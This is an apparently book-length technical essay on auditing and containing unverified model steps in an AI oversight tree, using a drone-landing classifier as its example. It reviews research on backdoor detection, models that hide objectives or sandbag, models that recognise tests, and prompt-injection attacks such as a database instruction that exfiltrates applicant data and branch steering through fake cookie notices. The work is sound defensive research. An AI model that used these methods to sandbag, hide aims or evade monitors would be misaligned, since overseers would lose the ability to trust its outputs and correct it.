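The best argument for treating narrow steps as harmless is that they lack almost everything scheming requires. A small classifier has no memory and no model of the people who use it, and it can send only one bit at a time to a rule that just counts. When it wrongly labels a technician "clear", ordinary error is enough to explain the mistake. Hubinger adds that a system that never models people should be much less able to trick them. On this view, designers should build trees from many narrow steps because such steps can't conspire, even though they can still make mistakes.

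The opposing case is that a model asked only a narrow question may still have broad abilities. Designers increasingly put general models at the bottom of a tree because they are convenient and accurate, and such a model keeps all its abilities when it answers "clear". A model trained only to predict may not stay free of aims either. Hubinger notes that a good enough model of the world can answer questions about which action would best achieve a goal, and it probably has to run some kind of search to do so. Even a model confined to technical problems might design another system that isn't confined to them. Someone could also tamper with a truly narrow model to make it serve their own ends.

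These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different models. If the officer trained a small classifier herself, on her own frames, she has very little reason to suspect it of having an aim and should worry about its errors. If she downloaded the same classifier from a stranger, she also has to consider a backdoor, which good test results don't rule out. There is a real possibility that a general multimodal model has an aim of its own. Experiments and the OpenAI incident support the separate premises, but for different systems and under different conditions. None of them shows a model that answers one-word questions about pictures pursuing an aim that arose by itself. She can reduce the danger by asking for labels instead of descriptions and starting every call afresh, but the model could still give false labels whenever it recognised a particular scene.

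## Auditing a primitive step

An overseer can look for these faults from outside, by giving the model inputs and checking its answers, or from inside, by examining its weights and internal activity. Testing from outside works for any model, even one that runs on a supplier's computers, and statistics sets clear limits on what these tests can show.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the officer draws n frames at random, finds out for each whether a person was on the pad, and sees that the vision model labelled all n correctly. If the model's true error rate is p, a result this good has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, she can reject every value of p for which that probability is below 5%. The boundary is at

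(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 frames the bound is 0.1%, so a model with a higher error rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20. One mistake raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and three raise it to about 7.8, so three mistakes in 3,000 frames give a bound of 0.26%. To keep Rule A's false alarms to 1% of clean landings, the officer needed an error rate of one in 10,000, which would take 30,000 frames without a mistake to confirm.

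The formula assumes that the frames are independent. About 3,000 frames from 30 landings aren't independent, because rain on the lens can spoil every frame from a landing. In the worst case they count as 30 tests, with a bound of about 10%. Taking one frame from each of 3,000 landings avoids the problem.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate of missed people. If one frame in 200 shows a person, a sample of 3,000 contains about 15 such frames. Even if the model labels all 15 correctly, it could still miss up to 18% of people. To bound that rate at 1%, she needs about 300 frames that show someone. She can't find them by searching for the label "person", because that search leaves out everyone the model missed.

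Rare kinds of frame may not appear in the sample. Crouching technicians in grey made up 0.05% of the test frames, so there is about a 22% chance (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰) that 3,000 random frames contain none of them. She would need about 6,000 frames for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For a jacket pattern that turns up on one landing in a million, she would need about three million.

### Testing the questions that the tree sends

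The officer can also sample from the log of the tree's calls to the model, which is the induced distribution. When a simple filter settled the obvious frames, 20% of the remaining calls were about crouching technicians. Fourteen random calls then have more than a 95% chance of including one such call, and 3,000 calls include about 600.

She still needs to know who was on the pad. A person who labels the logged frames sees the same pixels as the model and may also overlook grey overalls on grey concrete. Suppose the model misses all 600 technicians and the checkers overlook 180 of them. The audit then counts the model's labels as correct in those 180 cases and measures an error rate of about 14% instead of 20%. If the checkers overlook every technician, the audit finds almost no errors.

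Evidence that doesn't depend on the picture, such as a gate log or a thermal camera, gives better labels. The officer can also stage landings by having a colleague crouch on the pad at a recorded time. She can be certain of the labels for staged landings, but she can only stage cases she has thought of. The call log covers other cases, with less certain labels.

For some primitive steps, nobody can tell whether the model's answer is right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed looking instead for answers that break rules people understand. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his record.

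### Tests without labels

The simplest such test changes a frame in a way that shouldn't affect the label, such as mirroring it. If the model gives different labels to the two versions of 2% of frames, at least one label in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the model errs on at least 1% of the images in the test. The test can't set an upper limit on errors, because a model that labels every image "clear" is consistent even when many of those labels are wrong.

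The officer could also test a change that should affect the label, such as having an image editor remove the only person from a frame and checking whether "person" becomes "clear". But the editor may leave traces that influence the model. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measured this effect with a control in which the editor was told to leave the picture unchanged. On 500 images, the model Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer 9.4% of the time after the editor removed an object and 3.6% of the time in the control. Editing alone could therefore explain more than a third of the answer changes seen after object removal.

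The officer can also compare the model with another one. If two models are equally accurate and err independently, their rate of agreement c and their accuracy a are related by

c = a² + (1 − a)².

But the two detectors described earlier, each 99% accurate and with half of their errors in common, agree on 99% of frames. The formula would put their accuracy at 99.5% and so miss half of the errors. Because the errors of leading models are strongly correlated, agreement between models is poor evidence of accuracy. The frames on which they disagree are still good ones for a person to check.

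Finally, she can ask questions whose answers constrain one another. If nobody is standing on the dividing line, the number of people on the left and right halves of the pad should add up to the number on the whole pad. Someone in the middle of the pad in frame 40 can't have left by frame 41. To deceive her, a model would have to keep such answers consistent, which is harder if each call starts afresh.

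| Test without labels | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Changing details that shouldn't matter | Reliance on orange vests, lighting or position | A technician missed in every version |
| Comparing models | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both make |
| Asking linked questions | Scattered errors and contradictory lies | The same error in every answer |

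None of these tests reveals a backdoor unless the trigger appears in one of the test frames.

### Searching for a planted trigger from inside

An auditor can look inside a model for a hidden trigger without first finding an input that contains it. The longest trial of this approach was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams competed to tell tampered models from clean ones. For one round, the teams could train their detectors on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had a planted trigger.

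The two methods that emerged were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that pushes many different images towards the same wrong label. It takes much more computing and was arguably more successful, but it assumes the trigger is small and consistent.

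The report measures success by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best scores it lists for detecting tampering in image classifiers range from 0.86 to 0.93. For object detectors, which also locate things in a picture, the best scores are 0.93 and 0.96.

Such scores are impressive, but the officer has a single model to judge. Suppose a detector flags 80% of tampered models and 10% of clean ones, and one supplier in 100 tampers. A flag on her model would raise the chance of tampering from 1% to only about 7%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to about 0.2%.

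The competing teams also had many examples of the kind of tampering they were looking for. The better detectors from August 2020 generalized only slightly or not at all when evaluators ran them on models from the next two rounds. One team's later detectors did better. Detectors generally worked well across model architectures but were very sensitive to training settings and the kind of trigger. Most teams adapted their methods to work with little data, although the report calls that setting theoretically very challenging. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors would escape any efficient search.

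Clean models also caused false alarms, because they sometimes learn shortcuts that work like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. These alarms are still useful to the officer, because an intruder can exploit an accidental weakness as easily as a planted one. She can confirm the weakness by printing the pattern and filming it on the pad.

### What a model responds to

Interpretability tools try to describe in human terms what a network responds to. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such descriptions help people find flaws planted in an image classifier. The classifier had 16 triggers, four of which were kept secret. Two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. These triggers fooled the network only 18% to 40% of the time, so the tools can find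 fairly weak associations.

One of the two successful methods, TextCAVs, measures how strongly a named concept affects a given label and compares the result with a clean network's. If the officer had a clean copy of her vision model, she could use such a method to test whether "umbrella" or "stripes" pushes the supplied model towards "clear". But she wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, whereas the contestants knew there were four hidden triggers, each an everyday object.

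Other triggers were harder to recognise. One entry, FEUD, generated pictures of the triggers, and 100 people chose what the pictures showed from eight options. While 92% recognised the clownfish, only 5% recognised a trigger that gave the whole image the texture of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing. Casper and colleagues conclude that triggers based on an image's overall style remain hard to identify.

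*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced the benchmark behind the competition, explains why many tools miss unknown flaws. They analyse a model on a particular dataset, so they reveal only features that the user could have sampled in advance. For example, a map of which pixels influenced each label wouldn't reveal a response to striped umbrellas if no image in the dataset contained one. Tools that generate their own images avoid this limit.

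Most evidence about general models comes from how they handle text. TrojAI's evaluators trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to name. They compared a clean language model with one that had learned to respond to the word "playfully". The features seemed to match ideas such as quantity and music, but the evaluators couldn't identify one for the trigger word.

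The evaluators had more success with linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. In a set of larger language models, probes detected active backdoors with an average AUC of 0.998 when training had placed the planted response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. But the evaluators trained the probes on examples of the planted behaviour, which the officer wouldn't have.

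Interpretability can give good evidence that a model has a particular flaw, because the officer can test any suspected trigger by running the model on it. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has no flaws.

### Teams searching for hidden behaviour

Auditing games test the auditors as well as their tools. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another has to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in its reward signal and conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected the aim.

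In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, in which only some of the models were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. The red team prepared five versions of a large language model, two of which sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, could compare these models with a weaker one they knew to be harmless.

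In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three innocent ones. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes flagged one sandbagging model but also reacted to the harmless oddities.

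In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, which raised their score to two out of five. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Demonstrations from other tests didn't work. The officer could likewise retrain a general model on a few correctly labelled frames, but if the model sandbagged only on frames of crouching technicians, she would need to include some of those.

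The exercise can't provide reliable success rates because it had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round. The red team also trained the flaws directly into the models, and a model that developed similar flaws on its own might be easier or harder to catch.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured success on a larger scale by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering users, and taught them not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

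With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the audited model's internal activity raised success on the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the hardest models, success averaged only 22.2% across all tools, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone.

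Useful evidence often did not lead to a correct guess. When the agent could have models continue plain text but had to write the openings itself, it did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs. In another case, internal features pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. More capable agents might use the same tools better.

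Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the agent's success rate doesn't show how often it would flag a model that had none. In Taylor and colleagues' game, false positives made up three of the four mistakes in the first phase. The officer needs to know both the success rate and the false-positive rate, because if an audit flags most good models, she has little reason to believe it when it flags hers.

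Most of these tools also need the model to produce text. A small classifier can't continue a document or write a confession, so the officer has to rely on input tests and methods like those from TrojAI. She can investigate a general multimodal model in more ways, even if her tree uses only its one-word labels.

### A model's own account of what it saw

The officer could also ask a general model to explain why it labelled frame 41 "clear". The explanation would make the step less opaque if it identified what actually influenced the label.

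*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* checked this for eight openly available models by removing one object from each picture. If the model's answer probabilities changed a lot, the object mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The size of the change is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after the removal. For example, if removing a figure lowers the probability of "person" from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises that of "clear" from 0.1 to 0.8, the change is 0.7.

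The study then calculated the correlation between the size of this change and whether the explanation mentioned the object. Perfectly faithful explanations would give a high correlation, and explanations unrelated to the model's behaviour would give a correlation of 0.

| When the model explains itself | Questions about photographs | Judging whether a sentence fits a picture |
|---|---|---|
| After answering | 0.30 | 0.26 |
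| Before answering, step by step | 0.20 | 0.13 |

All these correlations are weak, and reasoning step by step before answering produced less faithful explanations. A simpler measure gave scores of about 0.9 or higher, but it counts a failure only when removing the object changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object. Answers rarely changed, so even uninformative explanations could score well. In a manual check, only 88% of the automatic edits were correct, so the true correlations may be somewhat higher.

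Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, found a similar problem in models that include pieces of an image in their reasoning. This visual material was often wrong even when the answer was right, and corrupting it hardly affected accuracy. They blame training that rewarded models for including such material whether or not it was correct.

A model can also disclose a bad influence in its explanation and still be misled by it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models about the colour of shapes and added misleading hints. On 50 pictures that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without hints, marks in the image led it to the suggested wrong answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the marks. When misleading text accompanied the marks, the model gave the wrong answer 49 times, but only 6 explanations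 mentioned neither hint.

The explanations were also incomplete. Of the 49 given for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the text, and just 8 mentioned the marks in the image. In a further test with 40 pictures, asking the model to set out its evidence and acknowledge any hints eliminated the silent errors, but the model still gave the suggested wrong answer 39 times. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, was misled less often. It followed the hint on 8 of 48 pictures with the marks alone and on 24 with both marks and text. These are fairly small models, and the researchers chose their main comparison after seeing the data. However, adding text also increased errors in all four models they tested on recoloured photographs.

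The officer might create such a hint herself by telling the model that frame 40 was clear before asking about frame 41. Warning the model that the hint might be wrong may not be enough to make this safe. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model that a text hint came from an earlier annotator who might be wrong, it still followed the hint on 43 of 49 pictures.

The officer can still check an explanation against the picture, but that mainly helps with the label "person". For "clear", the label she most needs to verify, there is nothing in the picture for the model to point to. She could ask it to describe each part of the pad, but it may describe the grey overalls as concrete.

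### Whether a narrow question hides the test

An audit is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Language models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which nine leading models achieved an AUC of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of an AI acting as an agent. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they act on it.

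A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* cites work in which models that don't reason before answering mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of it. Counting such remarks therefore gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests.

These results concern text. A question about one frame contains far fewer clues than a long transcript, but a general model may still recognise some. Staged landings might all show the same colleague, mirrored frames have backwards writing on the pad, and edited frames may have unusual textures.

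The officer can avoid giving these clues by auditing answers the model has already given. If she chooses landings at random from the log after the model has labelled them, the model can't have treated the audited frames differently, because nobody had yet chosen them. This works even if the model is very good at recognising tests, as long as it can't predict her choice or alter the log.

But the model may still recognise an important landing. If it gives false labels on one landing in 10,000, a random audit of 3,000 landings has a 74% chance of missing all of them. Such an audit also finds an error only after the drone has landed.

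### An audit plan for the drone

The officer could combine these methods in five steps, after writing down exactly which area counts as the pad:

1. Take one random frame from each of 3,000 past landings, chosen after the model has labelled them, and establish the truth from the gate log and thermal images as well as the picture.
2. Use the gate log to find 300 other landings with someone on the pad, and check one random frame that shows the person from each.
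3. Stage 60 separate landings for each known difficulty, such as a crouching technician in grey, and check a frame from each.
4. Run the tests without labels on a large number of other frames, and have a person examine every contradiction.
5. Search the weights for triggers, test any candidate on the real pad, and find out who trained the model and on what data.

If the model makes no mistakes in the first three steps and the last two find nothing, then it mislabels at most 0.1% of ordinary frames, misses at most 1% of frames that show a person, and misses at most about 5% of each kind of staged case. Each figure, taken separately, has 95% confidence.

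These figures also limit how often the verdicts can be wrong. On an unchanging scene, Rule B gives a wrong verdict only if at least 50 labels are wrong, so an average label error rate of 0.1% can cause wrong verdicts on at most about 0.2% of landings, however the errors cluster. Under Rule A, one wrong label can be enough, so the same error rate can cause wrong verdicts on up to 9.9% of landings. A pass would justify using the model with Rule B on an unchanging scene, if the officer can accept those error rates, but not relying on Rule A to keep false alarms below 1%.

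The pass applies only to this version of the model, at this site and in conditions like those in the sample. If the supplier updates the model or the officer changes the filter that selects frames, she needs a new sample. Checking ten random landings a day would help her notice other changes. If the model began to mislabel 5% of frames, she would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error within six days.

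A pass also would not justify using the model as a judge for trained debaters, because they would look for the frames that her sample left out. The same applies if an intruder can study the model and choose what to wear. The fifth step makes a crude backdoor less likely, but a careful one could survive it, and a general model could still have an aim that it acts on only in a scene she never sampled.

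## Designs that limit the harm from an unverified step

An audit can miss a careful backdoor or a rare blind spot. The officer may still be able to use a model with such a fault if the system around it limits the harm. One method from the 1980s gets correct answers out of a faulty program without locating the faults.

### Correct answers from a faulty black box

Suppose a black box is meant to compute a linear function f, which here means that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). To find f(x), a user draws a random number r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

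f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

If the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, then r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number in the range. If the box is wrong on a fraction d of all inputs, the subtraction gives the right value with probability at least 1 − 2d. This holds for every x, even one the box always gets wrong, because the user asks about r and x + r instead of x.

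For example, let f(x) be 7x, with numbers wrapping around at 101, and let the box be wrong on five of the 101 inputs, including 41. To find f(41), the user draws a random number, r = 30, and runs the box on 41 + 30 = 71 and on 30. The box returns 93 and 8, and subtracting gives the correct value, 85. One attempt fails at most 10% of the time, and a majority vote over five attempts with fresh random numbers fails less than 1% of the time. Each attempt uses different inputs, unlike repeated runs on one frame, so the errors vary between attempts and voting can remove them.

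Computer scientists call this property random self-reducibility. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues use it to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. They compare the method to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The method works even if the supplier chose the model maliciously, as long as the model is accurate on average, which the client can check with a random sample. The client's only other assumption is that the correct answers come close to following a suitable kind of function. The method is considered secure if its output is essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor.

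They prove that this is possible for three kinds of function. Functions of the first kind, such as shallow decision trees, take yes-or-no inputs and are dominated by a few strong patterns. The client finds the patterns by querying the supplier's model, then estimates their weights from separate data. The other two kinds are linear functions and polynomials of n real numbers. For these, x + r might lie outside the range in which the model is accurate, so the method instead picks points on a line through x, each of which looks like an ordinary random input on its own. It extrapolates from the model's outputs at those points to estimate the value at x, repeats this several times and takes the median.

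For linear functions, the method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. But extending a line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the truth, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For a small image with n = 150,528 colour values, the model's error must be about three million times smaller than δ. The loss of accuracy is larger for polynomials and grows quickly with the degree. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

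Using the method also requires a formula that links f(x) to values at random points, and for four decades experts had to derive such formulas by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, automated the search. Their program evaluates a function at related random points, fits equations to the results and tries to verify them. It found formulas for 43 of 80 functions, and for 64 when language-model agents suggested which points to use. One of the new formulas is for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks:

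σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

This kind of structure also helps a verifier check a prover. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to query it only once, even when the computation isn't robust. But all these functions have exact mathematical definitions, unlike a judgement such as "shows a person".

### Why photographs are different

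To correct the label on frame 41 in this way, the officer would need other frames whose labels together determine it, and each would have to look like a random ordinary frame. Adding the pixels of frame 41 to those of another frame produces a double exposure, whose label doesn't determine the label of frame 41.

Even with a cleverer formula, the labels would carry little information when few frames show people. If one ordinary frame in 200 shows a person, the correct labels for two random frames are both "clear" at least 99% of the time, whatever frame 41 shows. The formula would then have to get the answer from frame 41 itself, which would make it a person detector, and the officer wouldn't need the model. She could draw the frames from a collection in which half show people, but nobody knows a suitable formula for that case either.

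Adding random noise is a partial substitute. In randomized smoothing, the officer runs the model on many noisy copies of frame 41 and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved how large a change to the picture this can withstand. With two labels, noise of standard deviation s, and a winning label that the model gives to a share p of all noisy copies, no change smaller than

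s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. For s = 0.25 and p = 99%, the limit is 0.58. A printed jacket that covers 1,000 pixels and shifts each of their 3,000 colour values by 0.5 makes a change of about 27. The guarantee therefore covers slight edits to the video file but not the jacket.

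Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. On a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49% of the images against changes of up to 0.5. The method also doesn't stop backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a malicious supplier can corrupt the labels of a chosen picture and everything close to it, so the noisy copies all get the same false label. Self-correction avoids this because it spreads its queries over the whole range of inputs.

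Showing the model random crops could remove a trigger in one part of the picture, but a crop that leaves out the jacket usually leaves out most of the person wearing it. The officer could treat a frame as showing a person if the model detects one in any of 20 crops, hoping that one crop shows only the legs. But if each crop independently had a 1% chance of a false detection, 18% of empty frames would raise an alarm. The model may also mistake a technician in grey for concrete in every crop.

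### Answers that can't change the plan

Even if the officer can't correct an answer, she can limit its effects. She can restrict answers to fixed values, here "person" or "clear", and decide in advance which questions the system will ask. These limits matter most for general models, which may follow instructions hidden in the material they read, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, someone on the pad might hold up a sign that reads "The remaining frames need no check."

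The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the emails, web pages or pictures involved, and writes a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the program needs information from an untrusted source, the software passes the source to a second model, which has no tools.
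3. The software stores the second model's answer as a variable, with a tag recording where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the program uses a tool, for instance to send an email, the software checks the tags against security rules.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on verifying such programs, explains that an injected instruction can then only alter the value of a variable. The tags limit the damage from an altered value, for example by blocking an email that would send private data to a stranger. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

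For the landing, the program would request a label for each of the 99 frames and apply Rule A or Rule B. The sign might cause false labels on the frames that show it, but it couldn't make the program skip the other frames.

Many tasks are harder to plan in advance. An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before each click, but CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to see it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a response to every situation it could foresee. The program uses a vision model to describe the screen, checks a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and follows one of the prepared branches. An average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan went unused in any one run.

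This made the agents much less useful. Foerster and colleagues report that the design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. For that figure, they counted a task as solved if any of five independent plans worked, which happened on 62 of 109 tasks. With one plan, the agent solved only 31, or 28%. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the unprotected agent.

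### When answers become questions

CaMeL protects a single agent, but an oversight tree may contain many. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A user asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The second agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, wrote the instruction into its own program and sent the data to both the colleague and the outside address.

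The same thing can happen in iterated amplification whenever a worker copies the answer to one subquestion into the text of the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent it by splitting each request into an instruction and data. The receiving planner can read the instruction, which must not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The data are sent separately, and only the running program can open them.

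They tested five models on an extended version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack attempts per model and setting. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and none with the two-part requests. The benchmark's attacks were weak against some models, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. The better reason for confidence is that the design never shows untrusted text to a planner. On a separate set of professional tasks, protecting each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the two-part requests lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

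### False values on legitimate branches

None of this ensures that the values are true. Foerster and colleagues use the term branch steering for attacks in which a false value makes the program take a branch that the planner had already written. In one attack, they placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. As planned, the program used the vision model to locate the cookie notice and clicked there, which opened the attacker's site. In another, they altered the advertisement's pixels so that the vision model returned the wrong location. They tried checking the answers against the page's underlying code and against a second vision model, but versions of both attacks still succeeded.

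Suppose the officer's program keeps the film of an unsafe landing and deletes the film of a safe one. Under Rule A, if only frame 41 shows a person, a single false "clear" makes the program delete the film. The program follows the officer's plan exactly, but destroys the evidence that could have revealed the mistake. She can avoid this by keeping every film for a month, whatever the labels. More generally, she can write the plan so that a label may add a check but never cancel one, though this takes more storage and work.

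Foerster and colleagues add that an attack becomes harder when it needs several false values that fit a particular plan. Aggregators that tolerate a few wrong answers, such as Rule B, help because an attacker must cause several errors to change the result, but they don't help against a jacket that fools the model in every frame.

### Letting the model decline

The officer can also let the model decline to answer when it is unsure, and pass the frame to a person or a slower method. She then has to decide how unsure the model must be before it declines. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, sets this threshold from examples with known answers.

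Suppose she has 999 such frames. For each one, she records a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. She sorts the scores and finds that the 990th is 0.7. For a new frame, she keeps every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If only one label remains, she uses it. Otherwise, a person looks at the frame.

If the new frame comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the labels she keeps include the correct one. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces a high threshold, so people have to look at more frames.

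The 1% applies to all frames together, so it can hide many missed people, as an overall error rate can. The officer can avoid this by using frames that show someone to set a separate threshold for "person", which limits how often that label is left out when it is correct.

The guarantee no longer holds if something selects which frames the model sees. Suppose the model gives "clear" a probability of 99% whenever a frame shows a crouching technician in grey. Such frames make up 0.05% of the source, so the 999 examples probably include none or one, and the threshold hardly changes. If a filter then raises their share to 20% of the frames the model receives, the model will confidently mislabel all of them, and its error rate will be at least 20% instead of the guaranteed 1%.

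She could reset the threshold using frames from the tree's own log, with correct labels from the gate record. About 200 of the 999 scores would then be 0.99, so any label to which the model gave a probability of at least 1% would remain possible. Every frame of a crouching technician would go to a person. This works because the technicians aren't trying to defeat the threshold. Trained debaters would look for frames on which the model is even more confident and still wrong. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% in games it went on to lose, which suggests that such inputs can exist.

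Declining also takes up people's time. If the model declines on 1% of the 99,000 frames from a thousand landings, someone has to look at 990 frames a day. An intruder could increase that number, for instance by shining a light at the camera, to make the reviewers hurry. And a model working against the officer can report high confidence when it lies.

### Which demand each design relaxes

Each design lets the officer relax some of the four requirements for a primitive step: that it be accurate, use the right concept, not work against her, and be reliable on inputs chosen to fool it.

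| Design | Demand it relaxes | What she still relies on | Use for the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | All but accuracy on random inputs | A known formula linking the answers | None known for photographs |
| Noisy copies | Reliability under very small changes | Correct labels on most noisy copies | Slight edits to the video file |
| Fixed types and a fixed plan | Not working against her, in part | True labels, or branches that are safe when labels are false | Signs and hidden instructions |
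| Declining when unsure | Accuracy on difficult frames | Unselected frames and honest confidence | Blurred or ambiguous frames |

Self-correction relaxes the accuracy required of each step the most, but it applies to the fewest problems. Voting among different models relaxes that requirement only to the extent that the models' errors don't coincide, and the same limit applies to an aggregator that tolerates some errors.

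A fixed plan and a model that can decline to answer work well together, though using both takes some extra checking. They would still miss a technician in grey if the model confidently labelled the frame "clear". To catch such cases, the officer needs a reason to check that doesn't come from the model. If the gate log shows someone entering during 20 of the day's thousand landings, she can have a person check all 1,980 frames from those 20 films, whatever their labels.
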